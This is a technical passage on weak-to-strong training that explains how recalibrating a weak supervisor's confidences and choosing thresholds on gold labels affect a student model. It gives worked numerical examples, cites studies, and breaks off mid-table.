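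Free text has no fixed list of classes, so the simplest approach treats each answer as a two-class problem. The supervisor answers the gold questions, someone marks each answer right or wrong, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression maps the score to the chance of being right. The score can be a length-normalized probability, like the 0.83 of the four-token answer earlier, or a stated confidence. Some researchers use "Platt scaling" to mean a fit with a temperature and no intercept. Dividing the token logits by a temperature during generation changes which answers the model produces, and does not ensure that their probabilities match how often they are right.

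*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) samples many answers to the same question from the model, groups them by meaning and uses each group's share of the samples as its raw score. Isotonic regression on gold questions then maps these shares to probabilities. Suppose 13 of 20 samples give one answer, 5 give another and 2 give a third. The raw shares are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and the map might return 0.48, 0.12 and 0.05. These sum to 0.65, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would be a mistake here because the missing 0.35 is the chance that none of the sampled answers is right.

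## When can corrected probabilities change what the student learns?

A recalibration map can remove nearly all of a supervisor's calibration error without changing the student's decisions. Whether those decisions change depends on how the company turns the corrected confidences into training labels and how closely the student imitates those labels.

### What a correction leaves unchanged

Suppose the company keeps only the 10,000 weak labels with the highest confidence. A strictly increasing correction preserves the order of the confidences, so the company selects the same examples as before. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, but it gives blocks of examples the same value. If the cutoff falls inside a block, breaking ties by raw confidence recovers the original selection. If the company instead keeps every label above a fixed threshold such as 0.9, the correction can change how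 many labels it keeps.

Recalibration preserves the company's ranking only if the map is increasing in the quantity the company ranks by. The Platt map that corrected a class bias earlier ($a \approx 1.10$, $b \approx -0.675$) is increasing in the probability of "correct", but not in the confidence of whichever label the supervisor picked. It lowers the confidence of one "correct" label from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises the confidence of an "incorrect" label from 0.75 to 0.87 (its probability of "correct" falls from 0.25 to 0.13), which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can't reverse the order with two classes, because it treats both sides of 0.5 symmetrically.

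Binary temperature scaling changes no hard labels, so a student trained on hard labels learns exactly what it would have learned without the correction. Scaling does change soft labels, but that isn't always enough to change a decision. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly learns $\sigma(z/T)$ instead of $\sigma(z)$, and both are on the same side of 0.5, so its confidence changes but its accuracy doesn't. Temperature scaling can affect accuracy only if the student trains on soft labels and doesn't reproduce them perfectly.

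### The student averages labels it cannot tell apart

One reason a student departs from its labels is that it treats some inputs alike even though the supervisor scores them differently. For example, the company's large model might represent a set of answers about refunds in nearly the same way, while the small model's scores vary with the wording. If the student has to give the whole group a single probability $q$, its average cross-entropy over the group is

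$$-\left[\,\bar p \log q + (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)\,\right],$$

where $\bar p$ is the group's average soft label. The loss is smallest at $q = \bar p$, so the ideal student predicts the average. As Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, the mean is the best single prediction for a whole family of losses (the Bregman divergences), which includes squared error.

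A student can outperform its supervisor by averaging the supervisor's confidences over a group of examples. If the supervisor gives 0.9 to 70% of the group and 0.2 to the rest, the student predicts 0.69 for all of them, which reverses the supervisor's label on the 30%. This is an improvement when the group is mostly positive. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls a student's ability to fix its supervisor's errors "pseudolabel correction".

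Because the student learns averages, a correction can change the student's decision for a group without changing any hard label. Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.95 to 40% of the inputs in a group and 0.30 to the other 60%. The next table compares two corrections that both lower 0.95 to 0.70.

| Training labels | 40% of inputs | 60% of inputs | Average | Student's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
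| Raw soft labels | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | positive |
| After temperature scaling ($T \approx 3.5$) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 | positive |
| After isotonic regression | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 | negative |
| Hard labels, with or without either correction | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | negative |

The isotonic map lowers the high scores and leaves the low ones unchanged, so the average falls below 0.5. Temperature scaling pulls both toward 0.5, and the two changes nearly cancel, so the average barely changes. The last row shows that switching from raw soft labels to hard labels would also have changed the decision. A difference between the results of training on recalibrated soft labels and on raw hard labels therefore cannot be attributed to recalibration.

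Temperature scaling can also change a group's decision, but only if the group's average score is already close to 0.5. Suppose a group has scores of 0.75 on 70% of inputs and 0.02 on the other 30%, for an average of 0.53. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 0.63 and 0.125, which lowers the average to 0.48. The moderate scores lose nearly half their distance from 0.5 and the extreme scores lose less than a quarter, so the extreme scores gain influence on the average relative to the moderate ones.

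In general, the student's prediction for a group moves by the average correction within that group. For example, if the supervisor's confidence is 0.95 on 40% of a group's examples and 0.30 on the rest, the average is 0.56. Recalibration that changed 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.40 would leave that average the same, so the student would learn nothing new, however much the supervisor's expected calibration error (ECE) improved.

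Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a broader version of this for squared loss and students that are linear in their training labels, such as a linear layer on fixed features. In the simplest case, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The Brier score is also a squared error, so an improvement in the supervisor's Brier score is an unreliable guide to what the student gains.

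Their analysis also covers the choice between raw and corrected scores, if the two count as separate supervisors. The company cannot make that choice from unlabeled data alone, however many students it trains. In one of their examples, training on a supervisor's outputs lowers the squared error by 3 if the truth is one function and raises it by 1 if the truth is another, yet everything observable without gold labels is the same in both cases. With two candidates, the only missing number is the correlation between the true labels and the difference between the two students' predictions. The company can estimate it by training one student on each set of labels and comparing the students on held-out gold examples. The theorems assume fixed training settings and exclude full finetuning of a neural network, but this comparison is sensible for full finetuning too.

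### When the changed decision is the right one

The isotonic map in the table made the student reject the whole group. That is right if fewer than half of the group's inputs are really positive, and overall calibration doesn't guarantee it. The corrected probabilities have to be accurate within the group:

$$\text{average of } m(s) \text{ in the group} = \text{share of positives in the group,}$$

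where $m(s)$ is the corrected value of the raw score $s$. A map that is calibrated at every score within the group meets this condition. A map fitted to the whole gold set may not.

Consider three groups of inputs. In each, the student can't distinguish one input from another.

| Group | Inputs at 0.95 (positives) | Inputs at 0.30 (positives) | True share positive | Raw average | Corrected average |
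|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (360) | 600 (180) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| B | 400 (200) | 600 (180) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| C | 800 (480) | none | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

If the pool consists of A and B, 560 of the 800 inputs at 0.95 are positive, so the map that changes 0.95 to 0.70 and leaves 0.30 unchanged is perfectly calibrated overall. A student trained on the raw labels calls both groups positive and is right on 920 of 2,000 inputs (46%), while one trained on the corrected labels calls both negative and is right on 1,080 (54%). The correction improves overall accuracy but makes the student wrong about group A.

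If the pool instead consists of A and C, 840 of the 1,200 inputs at 0.95 are positive. This is again 70%, so the same map is again perfectly calibrated. But this time the correction reverses the decision only for group A, where the raw labels were right. The student's accuracy falls from 57% (1,020 of 1,800) to 52% (940 of 1,800), even though the correction makes the supervisor perfectly calibrated over the whole pool.

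A and B have the same scores but need different corrections, so no map from score to probability can be right for both. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated on many groups at once. It normally implies overall calibration, as *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) notes for the classes of groups it considers, but overall calibration does not imply multicalibration. Multicalibration is also hard to check with few gold labels. A group that makes up 2% of the pool will have about ten of the company's 500 gold labels, and the company does not know in advance which inputs the student will treat alike.

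### Accurate probabilities make training less noisy

The averaging argument describes an ideal student with unlimited data, but accurate soft labels may also help a student learn from a limited sample. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start from a teacher that knows the true class probabilities. Suppose 70% of inputs of a certain kind are positive and the student predicts 0.7 for each. Its loss is 0.36 on a positive example and 1.20 on a negative one, or 0.61 on average. With hard labels on 100 examples, the measured average has a standard error of 0.039 because the number of positives varies by chance. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is 0.61 on every example, which removes this sampling error.

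Menon and colleagues prove that, for any fixed student, the training objective has no higher variance with true class probabilities than with hard labels sampled from them. The variances are equal only if all possible labels for each input give the same loss, as when only one label is possible. A noisier objective is more likely to favor the wrong model by chance, so lower variance should help most when data are scarce. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) find a related benefit during training. Once a sufficiently flexible student has reached the true probability of 0.7, a soft label of 0.7 no longer moves it, but a hard label still pushes its logit up or down, with a gradient of −0.3 for a positive and 0.7 for a negative.

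*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the variance result follows directly from the law of total variance and does not by itself explain why the student's accuracy should improve. The result is also harder to apply to weak-to-strong training, because it assumes that hard labels are drawn at random from the true distribution, as gold labels are. A weak supervisor gives the same input the same hard label every time. Its mistakes are systematic, and replacing its hard labels with soft ones does not remove them in the way the theorem describes.

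The second result in Menon and colleagues' paper is more relevant to recalibration, because it allows the teacher to be wrong. Let $\tilde R$ be the student's average loss on $N$ soft labels and $R$ the true expected loss it is meant to estimate. With $p^t$ for the teacher's class probabilities, $p^*$ for the true ones and $\ell$ for the student's losses on each class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde R - R)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\text{Var}\left[p^t(x)\cdot \ell(x)\right] + O\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert\right)^2.$$

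More weak labels shrink the first term but not the second. With 50,000 of them, the distance between the supervisor's probabilities and the true ones dominates. Recalibration can reduce only part of that distance. For two classes, the mean squared distance splits into

$$\mathbb{E}(s-p^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(s-c(s))^2 + \mathbb{E}(c(s)-p^*)^2,$$

where $c(s)$ is the share of positives among inputs with score $s$. A perfect map replaces $s$ with $c(s)$ and removes the first part. The second comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities, and no map can touch it.

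Recalibration can remove 0.010 of the company's supervisor's Brier score, lowering it from 0.182 to 0.172, as found earlier. If experts always agree on whether an answer is correct, every true probability is 0 or 1, and the remaining 0.172 is all squared error in the soft labels. Correcting the calibration would then remove only about 5.5% of the original squared error. Menon and colleagues suggest that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect randomness in the labels, not the teacher's own ignorance. A weak supervisor's calibrated 0.7 on a question with a definite answer reflects its ignorance, so the variance argument fits such tasks poorly.

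Still, a small experiment in the same paper shows that distorted probabilities can hurt a student when all the hard labels are unchanged. The data came from two overlapping normal distributions in ten dimensions, so the true probabilities were known. Menon and colleagues distorted each one with

$$\Psi_\alpha(u) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|2u-1|^{\alpha}\,\text{sgn}(2u-1)$$

and trained linear students on the results. An $\alpha$ of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.82, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 turns it into 0.95. The teacher's accuracy was the same for every $\alpha$ between 1/8 and 8, but the students were most accurate at $\alpha = 1$, where there is no distortion, and did worse on either side. Since $\Psi_\alpha$ is strictly increasing, a recalibration map with enough gold labels could have undone it completely.

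This is good evidence that calibration alone can matter, though the setting favors it. The problem is symmetric, so with unlimited data the linear student would have made the same decisions at every $\alpha$. The lost accuracy must come from the limited training sample, as the variance argument suggests. But the undistorted teacher gave the exact probability for every input, which a recalibrated weak supervisor does not. Morad and colleagues' analysis of noisy teachers is also of limited help. They find that the advantage of probabilities over hard labels shrinks and eventually disappears as the noise grows, but they assume that the errors don't change the model the student converges to on average. A flexible student trained by an overconfident supervisor converges to overconfident probabilities instead.

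### Two bounds for a student that imitates its supervisor

Yao and colleagues derived bounds for weak-to-strong training specifically. The first limits how far the student's error can be from the supervisor's. With $D(P, Q)$ for the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, it states that

$$\left|D(\text{truth}, \text{student}) - D(\text{truth}, \text{supervisor})\right| \le C\sqrt{D(\text{supervisor}, \text{student})}$$

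for some positive constant $C$. A student that matches its soft labels closely can be neither much better nor much worse than its supervisor. To improve substantially it has to disagree, although its training objective penalizes disagreement.

When the true labels are 0 or 1, $D(\text{truth}, \text{supervisor})$ is the supervisor's log loss. Recalibration lowers it from 0.589 to 0.522 in the company's case, and a student that imitates the corrected labels closely should have a lower log loss too. But log loss can fall without any decisions changing, as it does under binary temperature scaling. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect better probabilities from the student, but not higher accuracy.

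The second bound is the one on calibration error given earlier, and it does not guarantee any gain in accuracy. It is also loose, even for pairs of models where it holds. To guarantee that the student's ECE is within 0.05 of the supervisor's, $d = D(\text{supervisor}, \text{student})$ would have to be below about 0.0025. At $d = 0.1$, the bound allows a difference of 0.31.

Yao and colleagues tested these ideas on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of answer pairs in which one answer is more harmless than the other. They used four GPT-2 models, and four Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. More capable supervisors made a given student more accurate. The student's ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Larger students also tended to have a higher ECE.

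In a second experiment, the smallest model of each family was still the supervisor, but the students trained for more epochs. The students' accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest student in its family, ended up less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which had reached 90.95%.

This agrees with the averaging argument if longer training lets a student distinguish more inputs and fit each weak label separately. The student then averages over smaller groups, and in the limit it copies the supervisor, errors included. Recalibrated soft labels could therefore change decisions most in a student that stops training early. Yao and colleagues did not test this prediction directly, because they never varied a supervisor's calibration while keeping its accuracy fixed. Their smallest supervisors also had little miscalibration to correct, with an ECE of 0.049 for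 Pythia-70M and 0.042 for GPT-2-Base. The larger students' higher ECE can't have been copied from these supervisors, so recalibrating the weak labels would probably not have corrected it.

### What the Bregman analysis adds about soft labels

Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the previous study, treat the supervisor as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different weak model. For squared loss, they show that on average over such models

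$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement} + \varepsilon.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ vanishes when the student predicts the average of the predictions of all the weak models that could have produced it. The student then improves on its supervisor by the full amount of their disagreement. Like the earlier argument, this one relies on averaging, but over possible supervisors instead of similar inputs. In their experiments, students trained on the combined labels of several weak models had a lower test loss than students trained on the labels of one, mostly because combining the labels reduced random variation.

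This kind of averaging does not replace recalibration, because if every weak model overstates its confidence in the same way, their average will too. But the inequality does not show that recalibration helps. A correction may reduce the supervisor's error and also bring the student closer to the supervisor's labels. The first two terms on the right can then fall by the same amount, leaving the bound unchanged.

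For cross-entropy, Xu and colleagues derive a similar inequality containing the entropy of the student's predictions, and they conclude that confident students are more likely to surpass their supervisors. The inequality does not establish that lower entropy is beneficial by itself, because the entropy appears when they split a divergence into two terms, and making the student more confident changes both. The result therefore does not by itself count against softening an overconfident supervisor's labels.

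Xu and colleagues' experiments on softening are more troubling for recalibration. They pulled weak labels toward 0.5 with the formula $\tfrac12 + \alpha(p - \tfrac12)$. For any positive $\alpha$, this changes no hard label and cannot move any group's average across 0.5, so an ideal student would make the same decisions. Real students trained with cross-entropy lost accuracy rapidly as $\alpha$ fell. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal. A student that starts near 0.5 learns very little from labels near 0.5, and its updates wander instead of accumulating in one direction. Excessive softening can therefore do harm that the averaging argument does not account for.

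A fitted temperature is usually much milder than the most extreme setting in the experiment, $\alpha = 0.001$, which made the labels almost indistinguishable from 0.5. The company's $T$ of 1.87 has the same effect in its three confidence bins as an $\alpha$ between 0.54 and 0.78. The result is more worrying for a supervisor with poor discrimination, because its corrected probabilities all fall in a narrow range. If that range is near 0.5, the labels are accurate but give the student a weak training signal.

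Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction in the loss, kept accuracy high even at $\alpha = 0.001$. Over a group of inputs that the student treats alike, this loss equals $-q\bar z$ plus a constant, where $\bar z$ is the group's average logit. The ideal student therefore predicts 1 if $\bar z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Dividing all the logits by a temperature cannot change the sign of their average, so temperature scaling does not change the ideal student's decisions under this loss, even for groups with mixed labels. A map that changes the logits unevenly can still change those decisions. In the group with scores of 0.95 and 0.30, the isotonic correction moves $\bar z$ from 0.67 to −0.17.

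They also combined the two losses, using reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of weak labels closest to 0.5 and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Across twelve combinations of supervisor, student and preference dataset, this raised accuracy by 0.03 to 3.2 percentage points over cross-entropy alone. They reported the best of several settings for the combined loss, which favors it in the comparison. They did not use gold labels to correct the probabilities, so the gains come from treating uncertain labels differently, not from making their probabilities more accurate.

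## How are thresholds chosen on gold labels?

A company that trains its student on hard labels needs only a decision threshold, the confidence above which an example counts as positive, and not an accurate probability for every example. If it also wants to discard doubtful labels, it needs a retention threshold, the confidence a weak label must reach to stay in the training set. It can use gold labels to set either threshold directly, without a recalibration map. A few hundred gold labels are often enough for a decision threshold, but proving that the retained labels meet an error target can take thousands.

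### The decision threshold

Suppose half the answers in the pool are correct, but the supervisor calls 65% of them correct. Its scores on 500 gold examples might look like this:

| Raw probability of "correct" | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 15 | 85 | 0.15 |
| 0.30–0.50 | 20 | 55 | 0.27 |
| 0.50–0.65 | 27 | 48 | 0.36 |
| 0.65–0.80 | 58 | 42 | 0.58 |
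| Above 0.80 | 130 | 20 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the supervisor accepts 325 of the 500 answers and labels 355 correctly (71%). Most of its 145 mistakes are incorrect answers that it accepts. Answers scored between 0.50 and 0.65 are usually incorrect, so raising the threshold to 0.65 corrects 48 labels and makes 27 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 75.2%, and the supervisor accepts exactly half of the answers. Raising the threshold to 0.80 lowers accuracy to 72%.

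If the company knows that half the pool is correct, it can find this threshold without gold labels by taking the pool's median score. But matching the share of positives doesn't always give the most accurate labels. Suppose only 5% of answers were correct, and even the highest-scoring ones were correct just 30% of the time. Accepting the top 5% would then give less accurate labels than rejecting everything.

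The general rule compares expected costs. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers at a given score, $c_{\text{accept}}$ the cost of accepting an incorrect answer and $c_{\text{reject}}$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{\text{accept}} < p\,c_{\text{reject}}$, which means

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{accept}}}{c_{\text{accept}} + c_{\text{reject}}}.$$

If accepting an incorrect answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold on $p$ is 0.5. Applying 0.5 to the supervisor's raw score instead is safe for accuracy only if the score falls on the same side of 0.5 as $p$. This is true of a supervisor that is equally overconfident about both classes, but not of the one in the table, where a raw score of 0.60 corresponds to a $p$ of 0.36. If accepting an incorrect answer is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold on $p$ rises to 0.75,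 and the best raw threshold in the table is 0.80.

Class frequencies matter when they differ between the gold set and the pool. Suppose the company collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect gold answers, but only 20% of the pool is correct. If each class has the same score distribution in both sets, the odds of "correct" at every score in the pool are a quarter of those in the gold set. The 0.87 in the last row becomes 0.62 and the 0.58 above it becomes 0.26, so the most accurate raw threshold is again 0.80. A gold set drawn at random from the pool doesn't need this adjustment.

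However, the most accurate labels are not always the best ones for the student. The student in the previous section averages the labels of inputs it can't tell apart. If the supervisor has the same error rates in every group of such inputs, it accepts a share $f + (h - f)s$ of a group in which a share $s$ is correct, where $h$ is its acceptance rate for correct answers and $f$ its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. A student trained on hard labels accepts the whole group if the supervisor accepts more than half of it.

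| Raw threshold | Correct answers accepted ($h$) | Incorrect answers accepted ($f$) | Student accepts groups that are more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 86% | 44% | 14% correct |
| 0.65 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 50% correct |
| 0.80 | 52% | 8% | 95% correct |

Only the 0.65 threshold leads the student to accept a group exactly when most of its answers are correct, because the supervisor then has the same error rate on correct and incorrect answers. In the pool with 20% correct answers, a threshold of 0.80 gives more accurate labels than 0.65 (84% against 75%), but it would lead the student to reject a group in which 90% of the answers were correct. Real errors are less evenly spread across groups, but a company that cares about the student should compare the supervisor's error rates on correct and incorrect answers as well as its overall accuracy.

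In this example, the choice between 0.50 and 0.65 depends on the 75 gold examples with scores in between. With 100 gold labels instead of 500, about 15 would fall in that range. About one time in eight, correct answers would outnumber incorrect ones by chance, and the company would leave the threshold unchanged.

### Why a fixed retention threshold is unreliable

Raising the retention threshold usually lowers the error rate among the retained labels, but it also lowers coverage, the share of the pool whose weak labels the company keeps. If the confidences were calibrated, the company could predict that error rate by averaging one minus the confidence over the retained labels. With raw confidences, the same threshold can give very different error rates.

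In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) had GPT-4o label texts and state its confidence. They kept its labels where its stated uncertainty was below 10% and used expert labels for the rest. Dividing the reported errors by the share of GPT-4o labels kept shows that 14% to 17% of the kept labels were wrong in each of the three text datasets. Lowering the cutoff to 5% reduced this error rate to about 3% for news headlines about global warming, but only to 13% for the political leaning of news articles. For misinformation, it fell to about 4%, but the share of labels kept dropped from 50% to under 3%.

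### Threshold-based auto-labeling

Commercial labeling services often set the retention threshold on gold labels instead. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyzed a typical procedure:

1. People label a random batch of examples for training and a separate random set for validation.
2. The system trains a model on the training batch.
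3. It treats each confidence score in the validation set as a candidate threshold and skips candidates with too few examples above them. For the others, it measures the error rate above the threshold and adds a safety margin. It picks the lowest threshold at which the sum is within the target.
4. It gives the model's labels to all pool examples above the threshold and removes them from the pool. It also removes the validation examples above the threshold, so that the remaining validation set still resembles the remaining pool.
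5. People label another training batch, chosen from examples on which the model is unsure, and the system returns to step 2. The model never trains on its own labels.

In weak-to-strong training the supervisor stays fixed, so the company would run steps 3 and 4 once, using its gold labels as the validation set. It would then train the student on the retained labels.

Even a poor model can label some of the data well. Vishwakarma and colleagues demonstrated this with points on two concentric circles, one per class, and models that could only separate the classes with a straight line. No such model does better than 50% accuracy overall. But in each round the procedure found a region where the current line was right, and it eventually labeled almost all the points with under 1% error.

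The drawback is that the method needs many validation labels. Their theorem bounds the error rate among machine-labeled examples by the error rate on validation data plus terms that shrink with the square root of the number of validation examples. To keep the excess error within $\epsilon$, each round needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ validation labels, so halving the permitted excess quadruples the requirement. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the requirement. With too few validation labels, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than $\epsilon$ at least a quarter of the time. One part of the upper bound grows with the flexibility of the model being trained. A company with a fixed supervisor avoids that part because it uses the gold labels only to choose a threshold.

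The experiments varied the number of validation labels and compared results with and without the safety margin of 0.25 times an estimated standard deviation. Each cell gives the error rate, then the coverage.

| Dataset | Error target | Validation labels | No margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two classes | 1% | 100 | 3.1%, 71% | 3.1%, 71% |
| Synthetic, two classes | 1% | 2,000 | 1.3%, 97% | 0.5%, 97% |
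| Movie reviews, two classes | 5% | 200 | 4.8%, 83% | 2.3%, 68% |
| Movie reviews, two classes | 5% | 1,000 | 4.7%, 93% | 1.6%, 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 10% | 10,000 | 13.4%, 44% | 9.0%, 32% |

On the movie reviews, the margin was unnecessary and reduced coverage considerably. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the system needed the margin to keep the error within the target, even with 10,000 validation labels. Each class had its own threshold, so each threshold was based on only about 50 of those labels. With 2,000 validation labels, the system labeled no photographs.

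### How many gold labels prove that a threshold is good enough?

The safety margin can come from a formula with a known guarantee. Suppose the company fixes a threshold in advance, $n$ gold examples score above it, and a share $\hat r$ of their weak labels is wrong. The true error rate $r$ above that threshold may be higher. If the gold examples are a random sample of the pool, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of underestimating $r$ by $t$ or more:

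$$P(\hat r \le r - t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r \le \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The company accepts the threshold if the right side is no higher than its target.

With an observed error of 4%, a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, 200 retained gold examples give a square root of 0.087, so the bound is about 12.7% and the threshold fails. It passes once the square root falls to 0.06, which takes about 416 retained examples. If the threshold keeps a fifth of the pool, the company needs about 2,080 gold labels to have 416 above it. Even with an observed error of zero, meeting the 10% target takes 150 retained examples.

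Hoeffding's inequality is cautious here because it allows for the greatest possible variability, which occurs when half the labels are wrong. The exact binomial bound is tighter when the error rate is low. Eight errors in 200 give an upper bound of about 7.1%, so the threshold that failed under Hoeffding's inequality would pass comfortably. Four errors in 100 would also pass, with a bound of about 8.9%. The binomial bound is therefore the better choice for a company with 500 gold labels.

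*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) applied the Hoeffding rule to weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles. The confidence score came from a small network that predicts whether the weak model's move is right from that model's internal activations. With 3,000 gold puzzles, a 10% error target and $\delta = 0.1$, the lowest threshold that passed was 0.895. It kept 16.1% of the pool, with an error rate below 10% among the retained labels. About 474 of the gold puzzles scored above the threshold, which gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points, so the observed error can't have been more than about 5.1%.

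### Trying many thresholds

The Hoeffding guarantee applies to one threshold fixed in advance, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested 3,000 candidates and took the lowest that passed. Such a search favors thresholds that look good by luck. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 independent bounds is wrong is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same gold set share most of their examples, so the real risk is lower than it would be for independent thresholds, but it can still exceed $\delta$.

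The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 3,000 candidates, $\log(1/\delta)$ rises from 2.3 to 10.3 and the margins more than double. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the best bound with this correction was about 15.1%, so no threshold met the 10% target. They kept the uncorrected rule for their main result and noted that the error on held-out puzzles stayed below the target in every configuration they ran. This result is encouraging but weaker than the guarantee the formula appears to give.

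They suggest testing only about 100 candidates, or choosing the threshold on one part of the gold set and checking it on the other. Testing 100 candidates would not have been enough here, because each margin would be only 18% smaller than with 3,000 and the best bound would still have been at least 12.4%. Using 100 candidates with the exact binomial bound would have worked if 0.895 was among them. With at most 24 errors in 474, the upper bound stays below 9.5%, even with $\delta$ divided by 100. Splitting the gold set avoids dividing $\delta$ but leaves fewer examples for the check. With 237 retained puzzles, the Hoeffding margin is 7.0 points, so the observed error would have to be 3% or less.

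Candès and colleagues need no correction because they count errors differently. They divide the number of wrong machine labels by the size of the whole dataset, including the examples the machine leaves to experts. This rate can only rise as the threshold loosens, so it crosses the target at a single point. Their procedure loosens the threshold until the upper bound on the rate exceeds the target. It goes too far only if the bound at the crossing point is too low, which has probability at most $\delta$. But a company that discards doubtful examples can't rely on this measure. If it keeps 20% of the pool, an error of 5% over the whole pool could mean a quarter of its training labels are wrong.

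The error rate among retained labels can fall as well as rise when the threshold loosens, so the company needs a slightly different procedure. It can fix the order of its tests before looking at the gold labels, starting with a strict threshold that should still retain a few hundred of them. It then loosens the threshold in planned steps and stops at the first failure. The final threshold can be bad only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passed its test, which again has a probability of at most $\delta$. The drawback is that one unlucky failure ends the search early.

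### Limiting the average error

A company can keep more labels if it accepts a limit on the average error instead of a bound that holds with high probability. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many wrong labels a threshold would let through. The company's supervisor was wrong on 122 of 500 gold examples, which suggests about 12,200 wrong labels in a pool of 50,000. Suppose a threshold keeps 10,000 pool labels, and about 6 of the 122 wrong gold labels score above it. After a small upward adjustment, the method estimates that up to 700 of the 10,000 retained labels are wrong, or 7%, which meets a 10% target. The method picks the loosest threshold that meets the target.

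Huang and colleagues prove that the expected error rate stays within the target if the gold set and pool come from the same distribution. In one test with 1,000 gold labels and a 10% target, Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions and got about 40% wrong. Their method kept 21% of the model's labels, with an average error of 9.9%. Selection with guaranteed risk control, an older method with a different guarantee, kept 8.5% with an error of 3.7%.

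These are averages over 1,000 repetitions, so many single runs could have exceeded 10% even though the average was 9.9%. The company labels its pool only once, so it may prefer the stricter guarantee. In the same study, results varied much more from run to run with 100 gold labels than with 500, but increasing the number to 1,000 made little further difference.

### When right and wrong predictions have similar scores

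A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a score that fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, trained an image classifier on 4,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The classifier was right about 55% of the time. They ran one round of threshold-based auto-labeling with an error limit of 5% and 1,000 validation labels, and compared three confidence scores. Because the classifier's accuracy is known, their results also show roughly what share of its right and wrong predictions each score retained:

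| Confidence score | Coverage | Error | Right predictions kept | Wrong predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax | 2.9% | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 14% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Colander | 50% | 3.4% | 88% | 4% |

To keep the error within 5%, a threshold has to retain right predictions at least 15 times as often as wrong ones. The raw scores don't allow this except perhaps at the very top of the scale. The classifier was trained until it made no errors on its training images, and it gave high confidence to many new images whether it was right or wrong. Vishwakarma and colleagues plotted the scores for right and wrong predictions, and the two curves overlapped heavily. Temperature scaling shifted both curves but left most of the overlap. With ten classes it can reorder predictions slightly, but the reordering uses no new information about which ones are right.

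Small samples probably explain why the first two scores exceeded the error limit. At a coverage of 2.9%, only about 29 of the 1,000 validation images, spread over ten classes, score above the thresholds. For temperature scaling the number is about 25, because fitting the temperature used half of the validation labels. These are too few examples to show that the error is below 5%.

Colander, the method that *Pearls from Pebbles* introduces, learns a new score instead of rescaling the old one. It trains a small network on half of the validation labels, using the outputs of the classifier's last two layers as input. The training objective rewards coverage and penalizes errors among the retained predictions:

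$$\text{minimize} \quad -\,\text{coverage} + \lambda \cdot \text{error},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A hard threshold would give the network no gradient to learn from, so a smooth sigmoid stands in for it during training. The other half of the validation labels then sets the actual thresholds. Colander can give different scores to two images with the same raw confidence, which no recalibration map based on that confidence can do. Its success is therefore evidence for better discrimination, not for better calibration.

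Vishwakarma and colleagues also ran the full procedure, with repeated rounds of training and labeling, on four datasets. They again set the error limit at 5%. Each cell gives coverage, then error.

| Dataset | Raw softmax | Temperature scaling | Colander |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 85%, 4.1% | 94%, 7.8% | 96%, 4.2% |
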